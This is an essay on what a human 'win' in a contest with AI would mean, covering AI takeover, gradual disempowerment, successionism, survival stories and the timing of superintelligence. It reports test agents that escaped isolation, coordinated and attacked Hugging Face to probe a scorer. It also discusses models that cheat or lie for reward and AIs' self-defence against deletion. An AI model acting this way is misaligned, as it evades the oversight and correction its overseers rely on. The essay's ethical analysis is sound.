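# Should Humanity Want to Win a Contest with AI, and What Would Winning Mean?

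## What a contest between humans and AI could be

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of what people now do, and do it better. Either humans or AI systems could then end up deciding what happens on Earth. In the broad sense, a contest between them is any process that could lead to either outcome. Examples include a war, an economy in which people gradually stop mattering, and a deliberate decision by people to give up control. Whether humans should want to win, and what winning would mean, depends on what human survival is for. Its purpose could be to protect the lives of people now alive, continue the species, preserve self-government, preserve human values, or bring about the best possible future, whoever lives in it.

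### Terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, but a system that also outdid the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their own work would. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that increases from animals to humans to machines. He says any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and knows only what observation and experiment can teach it. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October 2026 that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his worry requires only this sense of intelligence. Pinker has a point about knowledge, but a contest does not require superiority on a single scale. AI systems need only be better at whatever decides the contest, such as hacking,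 persuasion or running companies. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, add that systems of roughly human ability could threaten humanity too.

An AI system is *aligned* when its aims match what the people it serves want or value. For example, a purchasing program told to cut a hospital's costs would be misaligned if it quietly stopped buying gloves instead of finding cheaper ones.

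Three more terms come from moral philosophy. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog is bad for the dog, while kicking a parked car is bad only for the owner. *Impersonal value* counts the same whoever has it, including beings who might never have existed, so an hour of happiness for a creature not yet made would be worth as much as an hour of happiness for you. On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy make nothing worse, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems could be moral patients. The answer matters because, if they could, a future without people might still contain lives that go well.

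### Three kinds of contest

In an open conflict, AI systems pursue goals, people try to stop them, and the stronger party gets its way. An *AI takeover* is the outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control against the will of humans. Paul Christiano, a researcher who used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, offered a simple test for it in three lectures in November 2026. After a takeover, Donald Trump would have as little chance of stopping the AIs as a private citizen has of stopping the US military (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). The means described in the second lecture include cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons and commandeered robots (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Many people might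 die, but Christiano thinks human sovereignty would be over even if nobody did.

The AI systems in such a conflict must have a goal, but they need not hate humans or start out wanting to rule them. An incident in July 2026 suggests how small the initial motive can be. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. That motive is an inference by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days on site and relied heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.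 Christiano sees nearly all the stages of a takeover attempt in the episode, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over fully.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term *gradual disempowerment* for people losing influence through many separate decisions to delegate to AI, without any attack. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. It calls this "alignment", extending the term from AI systems to institutions. People maintain this alignment partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It also continues without deliberate effort, because firms and governments cannot neglect the people whose labour and thinking they need. In the United States, labour has taken about 60 per cent of national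 output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their spending and bargaining power. A state that depends on taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. A loss of influence in one area also spreads to others, since a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion in favour of replacing more.

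Humans can lose to different degrees this way. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while the economy serves ends they no longer choose. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The parties are a mix of firms, states, workers and AI systems. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as each firm fears a rival that keeps fewer humans in the loop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk caused by many agents.

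Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account every feedback makes matters worse and society slides toward ruin without serious opposition. Real societies, he argues, notice what new machines do to them and fight over it. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the companies replacing people would by then have a strong hold over the politics that coordination requires. The historical evidence is mixed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, answering critics of their own paper, know of no good case in which labour unrest permanently stopped automation in a whole field, and the Luddites failed. Yet New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, which protects attendants' jobs. If Jedlička is right, a gradual contest could turn into an open one,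 with humans on both sides.

People could also give way by choice. In a *handover*, they deliberately give aligned AI systems authority over major decisions for the sake of human interests; whether they ever should is disputed. *Successionism* goes further and holds that AIs should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, mentions people who think the planet would be better off with intelligent machines than with human beings, and disagrees with them. Giving way by choice requires no intention from the AI systems, which may only accept what they are given, so the conflict is among humans over whether to step aside. Humans could be said to lose if the choice turns out to be an irreversible mistake, or if a few people make it for everybody.

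### What control is

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control to AI seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not have won reliably.

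Control in this sense requires the ability to choose and change goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires enough resources to deal with obstacles, and parts that do not work against each other. If any of these fails, control is at least partly lost. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence loses some of its control without any AI system gaining it.

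The definition is very broad. By this definition, an airline whose chatbot gives discounts against company policy has lost control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are old and common. The idea is still useful because they insist on asking who is in control and at what level. For example, a family can run its own life freely under a government it cannot influence. They cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes AI systems that exercise power over people, or undermine people's power to get desirable things, from those that merely play the key role in settling humanity's future. With the last kind, every person might still get everything she asks for while humanity has no say in its future.

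### Whether there are two sides

The word "contest" suggests two teams, but it is hard to identify a single human team, since the people who would replace workers with AI are human too. Countries and companies also race each other, and according to BetaKit, Christiano sees risks in holding back from AI while rivals use it. So some humans gain, at least for a while, from actions that harm humans in general.

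There are many AIs as well, and that could help. The philosopher Leonard Dung has suggested that aligned AIs might hold misaligned ones in check, and Cappelen and colleagues tested the idea in a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligent AI is aligned. If there is only one, humans survive with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing. If there are very many, roughly a fraction *p* of them will be aligned, and provided they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones end up with about a fraction *p* of the world's resources. The expected share is *p* in both cases, but anyone averse to risk should prefer many AIs to one, because for a utility function *u* that flattens as the share grows, *u*(*p*) is greater than *p* · *u*(1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(0).

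Cappelen and colleagues list ways the model could fail. The AIs may fight, the misaligned ones may find it easy to destroy humanity no matter who objects, and the aligned ones may be weaker because alignment makes them somewhat less capable. One could add that the model treats each AI's alignment as independent of the others'. If developers all train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share the same flaw, in which case a thousand AIs would be no safer than one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone but organised themselves within days.

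A contest with AI would also be unusual because humans make the other side. Christiano writes, "We wrote some code, we ran that code," and asks how that could end in a conflict with the programs. He answers that training produces models that pursue high scores and will sometimes cheat or lie to get them. People have more influence over an AI's aims than any country has ever had over an enemy's, but they do not get exactly the aims they intended, and there is a contest only to the extent that the AI's aims differ from those.

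The idea of two sides mostly reduces to the question of whether humans or AI systems set, at the highest level, the goals that get achieved. Actual camps could form in an open conflict if AI systems with a common aim joined forces. Other kinds of contest may have no camps, but the question still has an answer. That answer may be neither, since humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, as the swamped court shows.

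### Survival stories and what they count as success

The case for expecting humans to lose can rest on two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive must believe one of these premises is false and explain how. They call such explanations survival stories and discuss four. The two "plateau" stories deny the first premise, the other two deny the second, and humanity perishes only if all four fail.

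| Story | Why humanity survives | Main obstacle | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough | Talent and money keep pushing AI forward | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country or firm gains by carrying on | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources, and human plans to control AIs, set their goals against human ones | Cooperate with AIs, so that they are content to coexist |
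| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Ever more powerful AIs demand ever more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor the systems closely |

Dung's rival AIs make a fifth story, which Cappelen and colleagues have since accepted.

The successes in these stories have little in common. After a technical plateau, humans keep their place because no rival ever appears. With a ban, humans would succeed by overcoming their own divisions, but they would lose whatever good the banned systems might have done. Oversight comes closest to winning in the ordinary sense, since people stay in charge and can shut the systems down. If rival AIs save humanity, people live on a share of the world that those AIs negotiated for them. In the alignment story, humans may not govern anything.

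That last possibility follows from how Cappelen and colleagues define survival. Their definition excludes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It allows what they call loss of control, in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. (Chin and colleagues use the same phrase to mean the inability to set goals and reach them.) Someone who cares most about self-government would call that outcome a defeat, while someone who cares most about how her grandchildren live might be quite satisfied with it.

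The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pointed out another gap: humanity could survive for ages at a miserable standard of living. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition leaves this out, but they doubt it is likely. They say that AIs in control would seemingly have to intend it, and that AIs that squeezed humans down to subsistence for resources would have the same motive to keep squeezing until nobody was left. The claim about intent looks wrong if Kulveit and colleagues are even roughly right. In absolute disempowerment, people sink toward subsistence because other bidders drive up the price of land and energy, not because any bidder intends it.

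### Why the odds matter to the question

Christiano sees a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. He would put the chance at about 50 per cent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because they will not. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, quotes him from a podcast in the same month as giving maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Christiano himself says that no quantitative model or reference class supports any such number. He gave the window for the near-term danger as six to twelve months in his first lecture and, according to BetaKit, six to eighteen months in his second.

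Estimates like these help show which goals are worth pursuing, though they cannot show that a human victory would be good. If humans would almost certainly lose an open conflict with a superintelligence, there is little use in aiming to win one, and more in avoiding it or making AIs that people can live with. If people had a century, they could postpone the question of what human survival is for, but on Christiano's timetable, developers and governments will choose between these outcomes before people agree on which is best.

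## Five things that winning could mean

Two people can both hope that humans win a contest with AI and still want quite different futures. Five measures of winning cover most of what they might have in mind, and for any two of these measures, some plausible outcome counts as a win by one but not by the other.

On the *living people* measure, humans win if the people now alive survive and do well, whatever happens to people born later. On the *species* measure, they win if *Homo sapiens* continues, however its members live. On the *self-government* measure, they win if they keep making the main decisions, such as whether to fight wars, who may own what, and what to do with other planets, even if machines make minor ones, such as how to time traffic lights.

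The *values and culture* measure requires human values and culture to continue, but AIs could carry them on without any human beings, by keeping promises, arguing about justice and putting on *Hamlet*. On the *most value* measure, the future should hold as much impersonal value as possible, whoever has it, so the best future might contain nothing that people today would recognise. Almost any future will fall short of the best one, so winning on this measure can only mean coming close.

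The table below shows scores for seven outcomes. The scores are based on the assumptions that each outcome arrives within the lifetimes of most people now alive, and that each is a *lock-in*, a situation nobody can change once the world reaches it. They are also based on the assumptions that AIs without experience never create other beings that have it, and that in the last outcome nobody keeps a biological body.

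| Outcome | Living people | Species | Self-government | Values and culture | Most value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans extinct, AIs without experience | Lose | Lose | Lose | Lose | Lose |
| Humans extinct, AIs flourishing | Lose | Lose | Lose | Depends on what the AIs care about | Could win |
| Humans as well-kept dependants of AI | Win | Win | Lose | Win in part | Depends on what the AIs do with everything else |
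| Broad human control with AI as a tool | Win | Win | Win | Win | Depends on what humans do, and on whether AIs can suffer |
| A few humans ruling through AI | Depends on the rulers | Win | Lose, for nearly everyone | Depends on the rulers | Depends on the rulers |
| Humans and AIs sharing power | Win | Win | Win in part | Win in part | Could win |
| Humans turned into digital minds | Depends on whether a person survives the change | Lose | Depends on whether digital minds are human | Probably win | Could win, if digital minds have experience |

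### Where the measures disagree

Only a world of AIs without experience fails on all five measures, and even that result depends on assumptions. Such AIs might preserve every library and obey every human law, and someone could call this the continuation of human culture. It is scored as a loss because nobody would remain to enjoy a song or care about a promise. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also points out that AIs without sentience could take over, outlast humanity and then create many other beings with very good lives. The most-value score could change to a win without the assumption that this won't happen.

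If the AIs that outlast humanity flourish, the future may hold enormous value even though everyone now alive has died. It is less clear whether human values would survive. AIs trained on human writing might keep much of human morality and art, or they might delight in things that no human could care about. The second outcome may satisfy someone who counts only the amount of value, but it is a loss for anyone who wanted human values to continue.

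If humans become well-kept dependants of AIs, they survive but don't govern themselves. They have food, medicine, families and theatres, but no say in any large decision. Their culture continues only in part, because some human values, such as taking responsibility for one's own laws, mean little to people who make no laws. The most-value score depends on what the AIs do with the resources that humans don't use, which could be nearly all of them.

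These two outcomes also distinguish two kinds of successionism. *Control successionism* is the view that humans should not steer the future. *Experiential successionism* is the view that a universe in which only AIs experience anything could be good, and perhaps better than any human future. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want AIs to rule over billions of contented people but be horrified at the thought of those people dying out. The journalist Sigal Samuel combines the two views in Vox, defining successionists as people who would hand the world over to AI even if humanity then went extinct. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes this definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*.

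Control successionism also differs from support for a handover, because a control successionist can think that AI judgement should override human judgement whether or not humans benefit. In the strongest version, AIs would overrule even people's decisions about their own lives.

Broad human control wins on four measures but may do badly on total value. People might use their control to create a mediocre future, and if AI systems are moral patients, a civilisation that treats billions of them as tools could contain a great deal of suffering. Sharing power gives up some self-government but might do better on total value, since both humans and AIs could then speak up for their own interests.

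"Humans go on making the main decisions" is ambiguous, because "humans" could mean humanity as a whole or only a few people. If five dictators commanded all the AI systems, humans would still make the decisions, but everyone else would have no more say than they would under an AI. The dictators would have won for humanity only in the sense that its rulers were still human.

The species measure is the easiest to pass. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests it with three cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves so few survivors that they can feed themselves and have children but never rebuild. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and art, science and complex language disappear. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but she thinks humanity has ended in each. She also discusses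 a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which the species continues but its culture keeps starting again from nothing, because each generation lives without knowing that anybody came before it.

An action can also help the people now alive at the expense of the species, or the other way round. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it threatens extinction, avoiding extinction might require people to give up travel, meat and washing machines, possibly to the point of real suffering. A pill that gave everyone alive three hundred healthy years but made them all sterile would greatly benefit them but lead to human extinction.

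### Extinction and existential catastrophe

People who write about the dangers of AI often speak of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses Ord's definition at length.

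Extinction and catastrophe in this sense can each happen without the other. Greaves notes that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction could be a catastrophe. She adds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of being, including an AI that we made, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the new beings had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Her examples of catastrophe without extinction include a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world permanently.

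A world containing only AIs without experience might not fall under the part of Bostrom's definition about annihilation, because those AIs might still count as intelligent life. It would fall under the part about potential, provided nothing good could ever come of it. Greaves avoids this problem by defining the relevant kind of extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient.

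Whether humanity has kept its potential depends on what "potential" means. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the dictatorship is worth 1. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, it remains 100, because people might escape. If potential is expected value, it falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1, or about 2. Greaves prefers expected value, because a regime that will almost certainly last forever is surely a catastrophe even if people have a way out. She rejects a third reading, on which potential is the value one could expect if humanity acted as well as possible, since people fear a permanent dictatorship precisely because they don't expect humanity to act that well.

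For anyone who adopts these definitions, winning means keeping a very good future likely. This is close to the most-value measure and can conflict sharply with the ordinary idea of a human victory. Scott Alexander, in his open letter to Pinker, describes a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as condemning humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave." Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, takes him to mean that never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe. On this view, humans could keep their species, governments and culture for a million years and still lose, because they had given up something much better.

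The definitions also allow winning to mean more than avoiding disaster. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed the term *existential eucatastrophe* for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, and Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI as a possible example. Whether a good outcome would count as one depends partly on how likely it already was. If humanity had an even chance of a future worth 100 and would otherwise get nothing, the expected value would be 50, and learning that the good future was certain would add another 50. If the chance had been 95 per cent, the same news would add only 5.

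### Who "humanity" is

Bostrom and Ord can call a future without *Homo sapiens* a success because they use "humanity" broadly. Bostrom means intelligent life that began on Earth. Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that any new moral agents we create should count as humanity too. Greaves, by contrast, emphasizes sentience. An AI that weighed moral reasons carefully but felt nothing could belong to humanity in Ord's sense but would lack half of what Greaves thinks makes humans special.

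Convergence Analysis observes that Ord's definition also doesn't track all the value in the universe. If humanity and its descendants died out and unrelated aliens later filled the galaxy with good lives, the extinction would still count as an existential catastrophe, though it might not be as bad. Someone who doesn't care who has the value should regard the aliens' success as a win.

Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that nobody can say what threatens "us" without some view of what we are. Two popular views are *animalism*, which holds that each of us is a human organism, and the *psychological approach*, which holds that each of us is a mind or self. If machines kept your body alive after all memory and consciousness had gone, animalism implies that you would still exist, while the psychological approach implies that you would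 not. In a thought experiment that supports the psychological approach, surgeons move your brain into another body and your mind survives. Many people would say that you had changed bodies.

If we are organisms, no silicon AI could be one of us, and if only such AIs remained, we would have died out. If we are minds, the answer depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness needs living tissue, ordinary AI systems are still excluded, though one built from suitable biological material might qualify. *Functionalism* holds that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If that is true, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and the right connections between its memories, plans and character could be one of us, though much cleverer.

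Sauchelli argues that some futures in which only AIs survive might not be our extinction. They could still be catastrophes, for instance if the AIs had killed every biological human. But the AIs might also be blameless if, say, they had tried and failed to save everyone else from an environmental disaster.

The argument shows that "us" is less clear than it looks, but it needs another step to show that the survival of AIs would be *our* survival. A theory of what kind of thing I am does not imply that I survive whenever another thing of that kind does. A new AI with no memories from any human life would be a new individual, just as a neighbour's baby is. If being the same kind of mind were enough, conscious aliens would be "us" as well. Sauchelli thinks our interest in humanity's survival rests partly on self-interest, and it is hard to see how the survival of a stranger, even one with a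 similar mind, would serve that. The survival of an upload, a digital mind made by copying a particular person's brain, could much more plausibly count as ours, because the upload would carry on that person's memories and plans.

Each theory also has awkward results. If our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that erased everyone's memories would be an existential catastrophe even if it left every body unharmed. Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates and people gradually have to replace everything except their brains and nervous systems with artificial parts. Animalists would have to say that these people had gone extinct, even if they later returned to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many who worry about existential risk would disagree, and says that anyone who does should stop describing AI as a threat to us as members of *Homo sapiens*.

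Sauchelli doesn't claim that any existing AI is part of humanity, and doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that would make them so. But AI systems might still deserve moral concern, as animals do without being part of humanity.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By that definition, humanity ends if uploads or AIs replace people, even if the replacements do everything that people can do. She argues that it may matter *to us* that our own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive without some further reason why kinship should matter so much. But her definition matches how many people talk about their descendants, and it doesn't count the three wretched futures in her test cases as a success for humanity.

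*Human* can also be defined by culture. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues that keeping humanity human should matter about as much as avoiding extinction, and says that a thread connects modern people to those who lived in Pompeii. The essay acknowledges that what counts as human is "awfully subjective" and uses Shakespeare to help define it. Someone who values this kind of continuity could prefer AIs that loved Shakespeare to biological descendants who had forgotten him, unless they also accept Finneron-Burns's requirement of a human body.

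### Merging with AI

Some people in the AI industry hope humans can avoid losing to AI by merging with it. In 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Altman's idea of merging ranges from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading brains to the cloud, and that he has signed up with a company to have his brain uploaded when he dies. More recently, he has said that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people, not entities that replace them.

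Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." According to Torres, many readers thought he meant that AI should replace people. The post describes a way of winning but doesn't mention what would happen to anyone now alive. It also doesn't specify whether the superintelligence would have experiences, so the outcome could belong in either of the table's first two rows.

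Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides how widespread the wish to replace humanity is. AI successionists want to build new beings that displace us. Many other people in Silicon Valley reject that and want digital *posthumans*, radically altered versions of human beings, to inherit the future. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. As Torres describes it, the plan is to create or become a new posthuman species, then let that species replace ours. Some people want the new species to live alongside ours instead. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it "totally implausible," because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

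The charge is strongest against anyone who measures winning by the species, because if everyone uploads, no *Homo sapiens* remains, however happy the uploads are. It is weaker against someone who wants the people now alive to survive and believes that they are minds. On that view, a successful upload is the same person in a new form, just as a butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar it used to be, so uploading everyone is not extinction. But The Nation raises the possibility that digital minds might share memories and personality traits so freely that the boundaries between them disappeared. Even a believer in the psychological approach should hesitate over this, because a person who dissolved into a collective mind might not survive as an individual.

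Torres also doesn't establish that coexistence would fail. People look after elderly parents, nature reserves and cathedrals without needing them to be useful, and posthumans who had once been human might care about relatives who chose not to change. But even posthumans who weren't hostile could outbid ordinary people for land and energy, as AIs do in absolute disempowerment. Coexistence would probably require strong protections for ordinary people, which posthumans would have to uphold for a very long time.

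Torres also treats some fairly cautious remarks as signs of a plan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out, but infers that it would die out anyway if posthumans ran the world. That is a prediction about where a technology leads, and a person can misjudge this without wanting the result.

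Less radical kinds of merging don't raise the problem, because a pacemaker or a cochlear implant leaves its owner human by every definition considered here. The Nation distinguishes such improvements from technologies that would turn people into something else, though a long series of implants could lead from one to the other without any single operation obviously crossing the line. The article also predicts that the rich would keep digital life for themselves. The people left behind would then face posthumans much as they would have faced AIs, and could become their dependants or die out.

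## What people now alive stand to lose or gain

The narrowest reason for wanting humans to win is that people who already exist have a claim against anyone who would kill them or make them worse off. One can accept this without believing that humans are special or that future generations matter. A fifty-year-old woman can object to being killed in an AI takeover for the same reason she can object to being murdered.

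### Self-defence

People may use force to protect themselves against a serious and unjust threat if force is necessary to stop it and the harm they do is proportionate to the harm they prevent. These conditions protect an AI only if it is a moral patient. If it isn't, switching it off cannot wrong it, and only the effects on others count.

The law usually allows self-defence only when a threat is imminent. With a superintelligence, waiting that long might leave people unable to stop it. But imminence seems to matter mostly as a sign that the victim has no other way out. If a kidnapper plans to kill his prisoner on Friday, and her only chance to stop him is while he sleeps on Wednesday, she may strike then. By the same reasoning, people could disable an AI before it attacked if they would get no later chance. They would still need good evidence that it was going to attack, just as someone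 would need more evidence than a neighbour buying a gun before using force against him.

*Necessity* rules out using more force than it takes to stop a threat. If engineers can stop an AI by cutting off its network access, they shouldn't destroy it. They can also switch it off and keep its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that someone could restart it later. No one can do that with a human attacker. Humans built the threat, which complicates the case. A man who starts a fight loses some of his claim to defend himself, and a company that recklessly built a dangerous AI might too. But its recklessness does not weaken the claims of the other eight billion people.

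*Proportionality* forbids killing a pickpocket to save a wallet but allows killing to prevent a killing, so using lethal force to stop a lethal takeover easily meets this condition. A takeover in which people lost only their jobs would justify much less force, at least against AIs that are moral patients. Harm to bystanders also counts, such as the harm to patients if shutting down every data centre also shut down hospitals.

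Being kinder and wiser than any human would not give an AI the right to kill one. If a doctor who has saved thousands of lives tries to kill a petty thief for his organs, the thief may fight back, because he keeps his right to life even though he is the worse person.

The answer changes if the AI is justified in fighting. If people were about to torture a million sentient AIs and another AI used force to stop them, the people would be the attackers. AIs that are moral patients would also have a right of self-defence, including against people who wanted to delete them for no good reason. Each side might then have reason to fear that the other would strike first, so the right of self-defence doesn't automatically favour humans.

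An AI might also be blameless, since it didn't choose its training. Philosophers disagree about blameless threats. Suppose the wind blows a man off a cliff and he will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may, because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka replied that the man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself. An AI with bad aims is perhaps less like the falling man than like a child soldier, who acts on purpose but didn't choose what made him want to do it.

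Otsuka's objection is strong when one life is at stake on each side. It is much weaker when a takeover threatens billions of people, since few philosophers would forbid killing one innocent to save billions. The objection would regain its strength if the attackers were billions of blameless moral patients.

### What the claims of the living leave open

A lethal AI takeover would wrong everyone it killed. But if AIs took control without hurting anyone, and everyone alive went on to have a longer and better life, it would be hard to find a person with a complaint. Whether losing a say in government would itself make people worse off depends on what makes a life go well, and people who never vote may not miss it.

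The claims of the living also give no direct reason to object to extinction by choice. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would die out without anybody dying early, and people who are never conceived have no complaint. On this view, Finneron-Burns's pill, which extends life but sterilises, counts as a win if everyone takes it willingly. The living could still object indirectly, since the last people alive might have no one to nurse them, or might badly want grandchildren. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility catastrophic even if everyone lived happily to the end. He is probably right, but this shows that the living care about later generations, not that the unborn have claims of their own.

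### The case for taking the risk

People now alive will die even if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might cure both. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a heart condition that would eventually kill the patient without it, not to Russian roulette. Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for existing people, and deliberately leaves out the interests of people who might exist later.

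The simplest version takes one line of algebra. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number they would have after a successful launch, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people (1 − *p*) · *L*₁ years on average, which is more than *L*₀ as long as *p* is below

*p*\* = 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30. If *L*₁ is 1,000 years, the break-even chance of death is 1 − 40/1,000, or 96 per cent. The paper instead uses 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people's yearly risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises the break-even chance to 97 per cent.

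A more modest benefit also justifies a large risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that *L*₁ was 60, the break-even chance would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 per cent. In general, if a successful launch makes the rest of your life *k* times as valuable, the break-even chance is 1 − 1/*k*. Someone who cares only about the expected value of her own life, and refuses even a 10 per cent risk, must think that a successful launch would make the rest of her life at most about 1.11 times as valuable.

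### When waiting makes the launch safer

Besides launching now or never, people can wait while researchers make AI safer, as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining danger each year, equivalent to a continuous rate of *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

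Waiting a little longer lowers the danger of the launch, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the danger has fallen to

*p*ₛ = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If today's danger *p*₀ is higher than *p*ₛ, the best wait is (1/*r*) · ln(*p*₀/*p*ₛ) years. If it is lower, launching immediately is best. With no safety progress, *r* is zero and *p*ₛ becomes 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, the break-even chance given earlier. The table below gives some results.

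| Danger removed each year | Launch once danger falls to | Wait if danger is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The table has 31.4 years where the paper mistakenly prints 14.3. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.

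Long waits make sense only if the danger starts high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough when progress is very fast, and waiting does little to reduce the danger when progress is very slow. The length of the wait also depends on how much life there is to gain. With *L*₁ at 60 years, safety progress of 10 per cent a year and a starting danger of 50 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about 19.5 years instead of 9.4.

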